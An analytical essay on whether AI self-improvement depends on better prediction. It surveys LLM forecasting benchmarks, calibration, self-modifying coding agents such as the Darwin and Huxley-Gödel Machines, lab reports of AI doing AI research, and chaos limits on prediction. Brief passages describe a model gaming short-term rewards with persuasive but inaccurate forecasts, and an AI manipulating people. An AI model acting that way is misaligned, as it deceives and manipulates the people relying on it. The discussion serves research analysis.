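A model's forecasting skill can fall even if the model doesn't change. Metaculus cites a benchmark, Daily Oracle, in which models' accuracy on true-or-false news questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. A model's knowledge of the world goes out of date, though its ability to reason does not decline.

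Skill at ordinary forecasting questions does not fully carry over to conditional ones, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement. A self-improving system would face conditional questions about changes to itself.

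### Calibration after post-training

Calibration can get worse while a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" compared the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions with how often it was right. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards, although the model had become a far better assistant.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair from outside. In Platt scaling, a standard method, someone compares a system's past probabilities with the outcomes and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The corrected probability $p'$ then follows from the original $p$:

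$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If events that a system forecasts at 90% happen only 80% of the time, setting $a = 0$ and $b = 0.63$ would correct this, and would also lower a 70% forecast to 63%. When Metaculus applied the method to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, about as much as a year of progress on ForecastBench.

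The correction adds no information about any particular event, and with a positive $b$ it never changes which of two events gets the higher probability. So a model whose calibration suffers in post-training may contain as much information as before but output less accurate probabilities. This is a counterexample to the step version if prediction means the probabilities a system outputs. It only slightly weakens the level version, because a correction with two parameters can reverse much of the loss.

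### Training a model to forecast

Developers can also improve a model's forecasts without waiting for a generally better model. One method uses questions that have already resolved. The trainer picks a date before the outcome and gives the model only information from before that date. The model reasons about the question, states a probability and receives a reward based on its Brier score. Training then makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. If three attempts give 80%, 60% and 30%, and the event happened, their squared errors are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, so training favours the first. A single outcome can favour a poor forecast, but over thousands of questions honest and well-informed probabilities receive the highest average reward.

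A model trained this way can beat a much larger one. Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod, has 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers set by training). On Metaculus questions kept out of its training, it got a better Brier score than Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters (0.179 against 0.211). The forecasting startup Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, until it matched Google's stronger Gemini 3 Pro. Most such results come from past questions, whose answers may have leaked to the models, and Metaculus judged that none of these models beat the best general models of its time. But a later Lightning Rod model, Foresight-v3, also did well on live questions. In July 2026, Lightning Rod reported that it scored 67.7 on ForecastBench, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters, on the benchmark's current scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

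Practice at forecasting improved these models' forecasts, just as a 45-minute lesson improved the volunteers'. There is no evidence that the practice made the models better at anything else.

Training on outcomes works badly for questions that take years to resolve. In April 2026, Arun proposed a way around this in *Recursive forecasting*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He imagines a model that trainers have only ever rewarded soon after it answers. It has learned to forecast the next week accurately, but when asked about an election three months away, it produces an impressive argument rather than an accurate forecast, because impressive arguments earned rewards when nobody could yet check the result.

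His solution is to divide the long forecast into a chain of short ones. In August, the model predicts what it will say in September about the forecast it will give in October. In September, the trainer compares the August prediction with the September one and rewards the model for a small difference. In October, the trainer does the same with the September prediction and the October forecast. In November, the trainer compares the October forecast with the election result.

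The chain ties the August forecast to the election. Suppose a candidate's September polls are equally likely to be good or bad, and the model will give her an 80% chance of winning if they are good and 40% if they are bad. The August forecast with the smallest expected squared error against the September forecast is 60%. If the September figures are accurate, 60% is also her true chance of winning. This closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established method that trains each estimate to match the next one.

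The proposal depends on someone checking the final forecast against the real result. Without that check, a model could earn full rewards by repeating the same arbitrary number. Errors can also accumulate. A model that adds five points of optimism at each step will be ten points off after two steps and fifteen after three. Repeated training should reduce this bias, because each step exposes it. Arun adds that the method fails if the forecast affects the outcome, as a widely published election forecast might.

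If he is right, such a model might have the ability to predict distant events well and still predict them badly, because its training never rewarded it for predicting them.

### The model, its search tools and several runs

The systems that compete with superforecasters use language models as part of a larger process. A typical system divides a question into parts, searches the news, produces several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus's data allow a rough estimate of what each part of such a system adds.

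| What changes | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Successive leading models in plain bots | About 0.9 points better per month |
| The program around it | Five best bots of autumn 2025 against a plain bot | 5 to 11 points better |
| The search tool | Eleven bots using the same model | No clear difference |
| Combining bots | The top bot alone against teams of 2 to 10 | From −4.5 to about −2 against the Pros |

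At a rate of 0.9 points a month, the surrounding program adds about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Most developers probably gain less, because the comparison uses the five best bots from a large field. The rows also overlap, since the better programs include search and combine several runs, so adding the rows together would count some gains twice.

The eleven bots in the third row, which Metaculus ran in spring 2026, all used DeepSeek-R1. Their results show that the choice of search tool matters little, but not that search itself is unimportant. In one live test, another system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high, and therefore worse, without search. Karger and colleagues found no benefit from supplying news to 2024 models. Later systems search repeatedly and follow up what they find, which seems to work better than receiving a single batch of articles. They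 may also find the market's own forecast.

Combining forecasts helps because the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors. If one run gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, their average is 75%. If the event happens, the two runs have an average squared error of 0.085, while the combined forecast has 0.0625. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.585 and 0.5625. The combined forecast's error is 0.0225 lower either way. It may still be worse than the best run, so adding weak forecasters can do harm. In spring 2026, teams of more than ten bots did worse as they grew.

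Search brings in new data, and extra runs make better use of what the model already knows, so both match Benthall's ways of predicting better. Neither requires a more intelligent model, though someone could call the whole system more intelligent. In these tournaments, people usually designed the search and decided how to combine the runs.

### Why a joint rise proves little

Since 2023, language models have become much more capable and much better at forecasting. Developers may have trained for both, so the gains in general ability did not necessarily cause the gains in forecasting. Google DeepMind and xAI submit systems to ForecastBench, and companies like Lightning Rod and Mantic train models on resolved forecasting questions. A developer that adds such questions to a general model's training will make its forecasts better than its general ability alone would. Newer models also know about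 more recent events, which helps them forecast whether or not they reason better.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would start with two copies of one model and give the first further training in mathematics and programming, with no forecasting questions and no newer information. Both copies would then forecast the same future events with the same search tools. If the first copy did better, general ability alone would have improved its forecasts. A third copy, further trained only on resolved forecasting questions, would show whether forecasting practice also improves mathematics.

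Forecasting may also reach a limit while general ability keeps rising. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think these events depend so much on chance that good human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy. If they are right, models could keep improving at mathematics, programming and research for years while their election forecasts stayed about as good as a superforecaster's.

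## AI systems that improve AI systems, by foresight or by trial

An AI system that works on AI would benefit from predicting whether a change to its own design, such as a different tool or training method, would make it more capable. A plateau in election forecasting would matter little to it. Benthall's argument depends most on predictions about design changes. But a system can also find out whether a change helps by making it and testing the result. Researchers have designed self-improving systems that use prediction and others that use testing.

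### Change only after proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and its goal, which is typically to maximise the expected sum of future rewards:

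$$u = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may also replace the searcher. Leaving the code alone includes searching for something better, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting.

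Every change to a Gödel machine therefore follows the strictest kind of prediction, a proof. But the machine's predictions don't have to improve from one change to the next. If the van program were a Gödel machine, it could prove that a faster search finds the same routes and adopt that search without changing its axioms about traffic.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine will also run out of time and memory. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt unproven changes because they worked when tried. Legg's theorem about unprovable predictors is another reason to rely on experiment rather than proof.

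Most useful changes to a modern AI system cannot be proved useful in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model that can read, write and run code. Adding a tool for running tests seems useful, but it may confuse the agent if its model learned to work with other tools. No one has axioms from which to derive whether the tool will help.

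### Change first, then test

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a trial. It began with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent could change its own code, including its tools, instructions and workflow, but its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed.

Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
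2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Testing happened in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140.

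After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a problem, with a model choosing the best. The improvements also worked with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

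Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and gains soon tapered off. So an agent that had become better at coding was also better at improving agents. In the other, the system always modified its latest version instead of choosing from the archive, and one bad change made later progress harder. The archive was useful in the main run because it kept two changes that lowered the score but were on the path to the best agent, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

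The process still uses some foresight, because a parent that reads its own error logs proposes better changes than random edits. But the process doesn't have to estimate how much a change will help, and the model that proposes changes never improved. The step version of the prediction claim fits these results poorly. Choosing the best of several attempts may count as better prediction, but a tool that replaces one line instead of a whole file probably doesn't help an agent foresee what the edit will do. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the agents' predictions, so this is a judgement based on the kind of change.

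Testing can overstate how good the best agent is. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks weren't easier in general. Some of the gap is probably luck. With 50 tasks, an agent's score is typically off by six or seven points, and the agent with the highest of many scores is likely to have benefited from luck as well as ability.

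The system was also less autonomous than its name suggests. People supplied the model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts model calls and test feedback as resources from outside the agent. People also wrote the procedure that turns test logs into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later version that can edit this procedure too.

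### Natural selection

Zhang and colleagues compare their method to biological evolution, in which nothing checks in advance whether a mutation will help. A mutation spreads if the animals that carry it leave more offspring. Natural selection is the extreme case of improvement without foresight. It produced the human brain without any model of the world or estimate of what a change would do.

Evolution shows that a process can improve intelligence without predicting anything. It is weaker evidence about the prediction claim, which concerns the system that becomes more intelligent. Animals with larger brains may well have predicted better at each stage, and humans, the most intelligent product of evolution, predict very well, as the level version of the claim requires.

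Evolution could work without foresight because it ran an enormous number of trials at once, each using few resources. Suppose one mutation in a million is useful. A population of microbes that produces a billion mutants a day tests them all in parallel, and a thousand carry a useful change. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench tested 80 agents in about two weeks. At that pace, if one change in a million were useful, it would need nearly 500 years to find one.

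### Predicting an agent's descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents when choosing which one to modify next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is often the wrong choice. An agent that solves coding problems well can still produce poor successors, while a mediocre one may have descendants that far outperform them. The choice should depend on how good an agent's descendants will be, which its current score does not measure.

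Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right].$$

$C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ can solve. Nobody can know this during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of everyone in the clade so far:

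$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}.$$

Suppose agent A passed 12 of its 20 tests, and its three children passed 7, 6 and 5 of their 20. Agent B passed 8 of 20, and its three children passed 11, 12 and 13. A's own score is higher, 60% to 40%. But when each agent is counted together with its children, as its clade, the estimate is 30 out of 80 (37.5%) for A and 44 out of 80 (55%) for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually modify B.

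The word "usually" is needed because the machine chooses partly at random. For each agent, it draws a success rate that is plausible given the clade's results, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so its agent sometimes gets the highest draw even if the results so far are poor. The machine also runs tests one at a time and gives more of them to agents that do well. The best agents therefore count for more in the pooled average, which brings the average closer to the maximum in the definition.

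Wang and colleagues tested how well each method predicted an agent's potential by comparing the method's rating of the agent with the best score among the agent's descendants. The table gives the correlations, with more weight on ratings based on more tests. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, is another system that relies on current scores.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
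| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The researchers removed results that would have given the clade estimate an unfair advantage, such as those from the branch containing the best descendant. But on SWE-bench, the clade estimate's advantage depends on how the ratings are weighted. If every rating counts equally, the three correlations are 0.44, 0.41 and 0.51.

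Better foresight about descendants led to somewhat better agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each ran 800 tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computation was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, though some of the reduction came from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

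Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, in a simplified setting where proofs use no resources and only the final agent matters. The estimate of CMP therefore takes the place of the proof, but their system gets that estimate from trials. For a new agent with no descendants, the estimate is just the agent's own score.

### What a screen saves

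Foresight and trial can also work together if a system predicts which changes are promising and tests only those. If one proposed change in a hundred helps, blind testing needs about 100 tests per success. A quick screening step might pass 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 80 of the 100 good changes and 1,980 of the 9,900 bad ones would pass. The system would then run 2,060 tests to find 80 improvements, or about 26 tests per success.

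In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of changes are good and the screen passes a fraction $g$ of the good ones and $b$ of the bad ones, the number of tests per success is

$$1 + \frac{b}{g}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

How much this matters depends on what a test costs.

| Length of one test | Blind testing | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 26 minutes |
| One day | 100 days | 26 days |
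| One month | 8.3 years | 2.1 years |

The screen also rejects a fifth of the good changes, so the system must propose and judge 125 changes for each success instead of 100. If a judgement takes a minute, screening takes about two hours per success. That is a waste of time if a test also takes a minute, but negligible if a test takes a month. The rejected fifth could account for more than a fifth of the possible gains if the screen tends to reject unusual ideas and those ideas produce the largest gains. A system can reduce this loss by occasionally testing a change that the screen rejected.

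In Bostrom's equation, this screen cuts recalcitrance to about a quarter, as long as making and judging proposals takes little compute. Growth is then about four times as fast, but the growth curve keeps the same shape. A self-improving system without a screen would still improve, but more slowly.

Foresight has to improve only if good changes get rarer and nothing else compensates. Suppose the easy improvements run out and only one change in a thousand helps. The same screen would then leave about 250 tests per success. To get back to 26 tests, the screen would have to let through only 2% of the bad changes instead of 20%. This version of Benthall's argument works, because each step would be harder than the last for a system whose predictions could not improve. The system could still keep up its pace by using a tenth of the resources for each test or running ten times as many tests at once.

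### How well models and researchers predict results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this kind of foresight. They took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked language models to predict which idea had done better without seeing the results. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for searching earlier papers, GPT-4.1 predicted 77% of 1,585 newer pairs correctly.

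On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time. Groups of five researchers, voting on topics close to their own work, were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The difference is 29 correct answers against 22, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend on a project of their own. Still, if experts' first impressions are this poor, people have been improving AI mostly by trial, without much foresight of this kind.

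Published papers leave out many ideas that failed, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons based on unpublished ideas. It got 63.6% right. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Testing each idea had taken researchers 103 hours on average, so even a modestly accurate screen could save a lot of work.

A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), found that much smaller models can learn the skill. Training on about 10,600 pairs of ideas raised the score of a model with eight billion parameters from roughly 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training. In both studies, a model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the ideas in both orders, so guessing afresh each time would score 25%. Outside language processing,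 the small model fell to 45.7%, level with GPT-5. It had learned to predict results in one field without becoming nearly as capable as GPT-5 overall.

Choosing between two ideas doesn't reveal how much either would help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five leading models to predict how much each proposed change would alter the score on one of eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying the author of a passage or the breed of a dog. Language models had proposed the changes, and the table covers the 269 that produced usable results.

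| Model | Variance explained | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% |

All five models underestimated large changes. When a change was worth two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Its predictions explained 94% of the variance on one task but only 39% on another. More time to reason helped the three strongest models, raising the share of variance explained by Opus 5.5 from 35% to 49%. As with AlphaGo Zero's search, the extra computation improved predictions without new data.

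If Opus 5.5's errors fell equally on good and bad changes, it would pass 82% of the good ones and 18% of the bad ones. This is almost the same as the screen in the example, and would mean running 23 tests per success. Opus 5.5 would probably do worse in practice, because Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would harm the score as often as for changes that would help, and a deliberately harmful change may be easier to recognise than a failed attempt to improve it. They conclude that models can already help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace them.

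*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests such judgement by having a model decide which experiments to run and interpret the results, while a second, fixed model writes all the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert's result on each of eight research problems as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

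By this measure, the leading models' efficiency doubled about every three months from December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The recent gain is therefore mainly that models reach a good result with less computation, as they would with better foresight. But a model could also save computation by designing smaller experiments or learning more from each result, so the test doesn't isolate prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback, where a wrong guess matters little.

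### Scaling laws

AI developers already rely on forecasts for their most expensive experiments. A large training run can cost too much to repeat, so developers train a series of small models first and fit a curve to the results. Such a curve is called a scaling law, and a common form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

In the equation $L = E + AC^{-\alpha}$, $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $C$ is the amount of computation, $E$ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve. Suppose a small run ends 1.00 above the floor, a run ten times as large ends 0.80 above it, and a run a hundred times as large ends 0.64 above it. Each tenfold increase cuts the excess error by a fifth. The developer can then forecast that a run 10,000 times as large as the first will end about 0.41 above the floor, and decide whether that is worth the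 money.

A forecast like this can replace many full-sized trials, but only for questions the curve covers. The curve extends one training method to a larger scale, so a developer comparing two methods needs a curve for each, and the curves may cross beyond the range of the small runs. The developer also can't tell exactly which new abilities the model will have from a lower error in predicting text.

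Forecasts that draw on past training runs can be more accurate than a simple fitted curve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting how a run will turn out, including a language model trained on records of earlier runs. On one collection of basic-training runs, the average error was 0.349 for a fitted power law and 0.123 for the language model. On another, the two were nearly equal, at 0.258 and 0.247. On runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the language model did worse than assuming that the last measured value would not change.

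### What the laboratories report

AI companies report how much of their research their own systems do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities.

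These figures measure lines of code, shares of work and the length of tasks, not prediction. An agent could lead a project by foreseeing which experiment would succeed, or by running 50 experiments overnight and keeping the best, and the figures would look the same. They are evidence that AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI, but not of how much foresight the work takes. To find out, a laboratory could have its agents record a probability of success before each experiment, then publish the Brier scores.

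### Learning to predict from the tests

A defender of the prediction claim could reply that trial soon leads to foresight. Every test produces a record of a change and its result, and a system can learn from those records which changes tend to work. A system that starts by testing blindly would then develop, as a by-product, a way to screen changes before testing them. The clade estimate of the Huxley-Gödel Machine is a simple example, and the models that Wen, Mule and their colleagues trained also learned from the results of earlier research.

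Researchers are now building prediction into automated research. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict what a machine-learning program will do when it runs, including its score and why it might fail. It was 13 to 1,061 times faster than the general models in the comparison, fast enough to screen many candidates. It was least accurate about programs that run out of time. Looking up the record of a similar program rarely gave the right cause of failure, because a one-line difference can cause a different error. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model is instructed to estimate the gain from a proposed experiment and is given any results from earlier experiments in the same project. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* mentions a system called Dream-RSI, which replays its past discoveries to improve how it explores, without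 changing the coding agent itself.

This reply makes the prediction claim more plausible as a description of how self-improving systems will usually develop. But the step version still fails, because a system can improve without learning from the records. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of its tests, and its agents improved even though its underlying model never trained on that archive. The reply also weakens Benthall's conclusion. If a system can learn to predict from its own tests, then predictions about self-improvement aren't especially hard to improve from within, provided the system has the hardware to run the tests.

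Learning to predict which changes will help will be slowest when tests take a long time, which is also when prediction is most useful. A system that runs one month-long test at a time gets only twelve results a year to learn from. A system whose tests take a minute can get over half a million, but it has little need to screen changes before testing them. The slower system could learn from small experiments instead, as developers do with scaling laws, but some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

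## Pinball and other systems that cannot be predicted for long

Some things stay unpredictable no matter how many tests one runs. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so two situations that nobody could tell apart eventually lead to completely different results. Jeffrey Heninger, writing in 2023 for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used pinball to show how quickly this can happen. If no amount of intelligence can overcome this limit on prediction, then either skill is limited too, or it doesn't depend on that kind of prediction.

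### Twelve bounces

Heninger's pinball table is flat and has no friction. Three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm, form a triangle with gaps $L$ of 5 cm between them. The player launches the ball once and wants it to bounce among the disks for as long as possible. The physics is simple, since the ball travels in straight lines and leaves each disk at the angle at which it arrived.

Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance $d$ apart. They hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least $d/R$. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls' paths now spread apart at an angle of at least $2d/R$. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

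$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d.$$

The same thing happens at every bounce, so after $N$ bounces the distance is at least $5^N d$. The table starts with an uncertainty of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Uncertainty about the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After eight bounces, the uncertainty in the ball's position is still no wider than a fine hair. After twelve, it is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk might miss it completely.

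Measuring the ball's position more precisely helps very little. A measurement a thousand times finer extends the prediction by about four bounces ($\ln 1000/\ln 5 \approx 4.3$). Benthall found no limit to what better data can add to a prediction, and pinball has no mathematical limit either, but each extra bounce requires data five times as precise. More computation doesn't help once the calculation is more exact than the measurements.

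Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best possible precision, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. This is probably too strict, since the principle alone would allow a precision of very roughly $10^{-17}$ metres for an 80-gram steel ball, which would raise the limit on prediction to about 22 bounces. Heat would make the limit lower, because the atoms in the ball and the disks are always vibrating. Even 22 bounces is a low limit, though, and more thinking would not raise it.

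### What chaos rules out

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature and could predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that such an intellect would need perfect measurements. With approximate measurements, it could not predict a chaotic system for long, even approximately. They conclude that some tasks have a "low ceiling" that even a machine with unlimited computing power could not get past. In their view, such a machine's intelligence would be much less useful in these tasks, though not useless.

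Heninger and Johnson's main example from outside games is the weather. They wrote that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about one day per decade. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the gain has been steady because exponentially more computing power went into a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day of forecast.

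The statistics of a chaotic system are usually still predictable. We can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but we can look up how often it rains there in July. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. However, Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems the statistics themselves change chaotically, which makes even the averages unpredictable.

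AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos in the brain likely makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely over a long time. It therefore dismisses stories in which a superintelligent machine gains power by making a single remark that sets off a long chain of events, because no intelligence could foresee every link. But this unpredictability does little to protect people from ordinary manipulation. A good salesman doesn't need to predict what a customer will think days later, because he can watch her reactions and adjust his pitch.

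### Staying out of the chaos

Heninger explains why some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball bounces chaotically, so they score highly without predicting a long series of bounces. Heninger had introduced pinball to show that chaos limits skill, but his calculation shows a limit only on how long anyone can keep the ball among the three disks with a single launch, not on the score of a player who keeps it elsewhere.

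For pinball, the level version of the prediction claim fails if it refers to the ball's path over many bounces, but it looks correct for the effect of the next shot, because a professional has to know where the ball will go when she hits it up the ramp.

People deal with the weather in much the same way, by building roofs that work whether or not anyone forecast the rain. Chaotic weather did not prevent people from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees, so it is not a good reason to think a machine couldn't become far more capable than people. In a contest, the limit on prediction applies to both sides, and a player who can foresee eight bounces still has an advantage over one who can foresee four.

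### Correcting after every bounce

An agent can also control a chaotic system directly. Heninger's player is allowed to touch the ball only once, but suppose she could also use a camera and a magnet to push it slightly after each bounce. Each push returns the ball to within 0.1 mm of the planned path, and each bounce multiplies the remaining error by five.

If she pushes the ball only at the start, the error grows to 0.5 mm, 2.5 mm, 12.5 mm and then 62.5 mm, so she loses the ball after four bounces. If she pushes it after every bounce, the error grows from 0.1 mm to only 0.5 mm before the next push brings it back to 0.1 mm. She can continue this way for a thousand bounces without ever forecasting beyond the next one.

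She does need that short forecast, because she has to know what a push will do. Suppose her camera is perfect but each push removes a share $k$ of the error instead of all of it. The error $e$ then changes from one bounce to the next by

$$e_{n+1} = 5(1-k)\,e_n.$$

This shrinks only if $k$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, so she has to predict the effect of a push to within 20%. If she pushes less often, she has to be more accurate.

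| Bounces between pushes | Error before the next push (imperfect camera) | Accuracy needed in predicting a push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm | Within 20% |
| 2 | 2.5 mm | Within 4% |
| 3 | 12.5 mm | Within 0.8% |
| 4 | 62.5 mm | Ball already lost |

Fast correction can therefore make up for poor prediction. If she learned to push after every bounce instead of every third one, she could keep the ball in play with a much cruder idea of what the magnet does. She would play better without predicting better, which is another case against the step version. AI Impacts similarly expects a machine to beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic areas.

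Engineers use the same method on systems that are far more chaotic than pinball. In a fusion reactor, fast magnetic controls hold a turbulent plasma in place, although nobody could predict its motion in detail for long. Some controllers don't predict at all. An upside-down rigid pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. The motor runs without measuring or estimating the pendulum's motion. The engineer made the only prediction when she designed the machine and worked out how fast the motor had to shake the pivot.

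Controlling such a system requires observing it and acting on it with enough force before the error grows too large. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather to some extent, such as by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day. An agent that lost its connection to the system for two weeks would also lose control of it.

### When long forecasts are worth having

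Economists have studied how much a long forecast is worth to someone who can change course. In the model that Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, use, a decision-maker pays for being badly adapted to current conditions and also pays for every change she makes. Suppose the van company decides each month how many vans to run. If the ideal number is $\theta$, and the company changes its fleet from $X_n$ to $X_{n+1}$, its loss that month is

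$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X_{n+1}-\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\,(X_{n+1}-X_n)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how expensive change is. Because of the square, adding ten vans at once costs ten times as much as adding one van a month for ten months. A long forecast is useful because it lets the company start early and change gradually.

If changing the fleet is free, long forecasts are worthless, because the company can wait until each month arrives and choose the best fleet for it. If changing the fleet is expensive, the best policy is a weighted average of the present fleet and the forecasts for all future months, with less weight on later months. In their 2018 working paper, Millner and Heyen call $\alpha = 3$ fairly large. With that value and a monthly discount of 5%, the forecast for ten months ahead gets about 1/400 as much weight as the current month's forecast.

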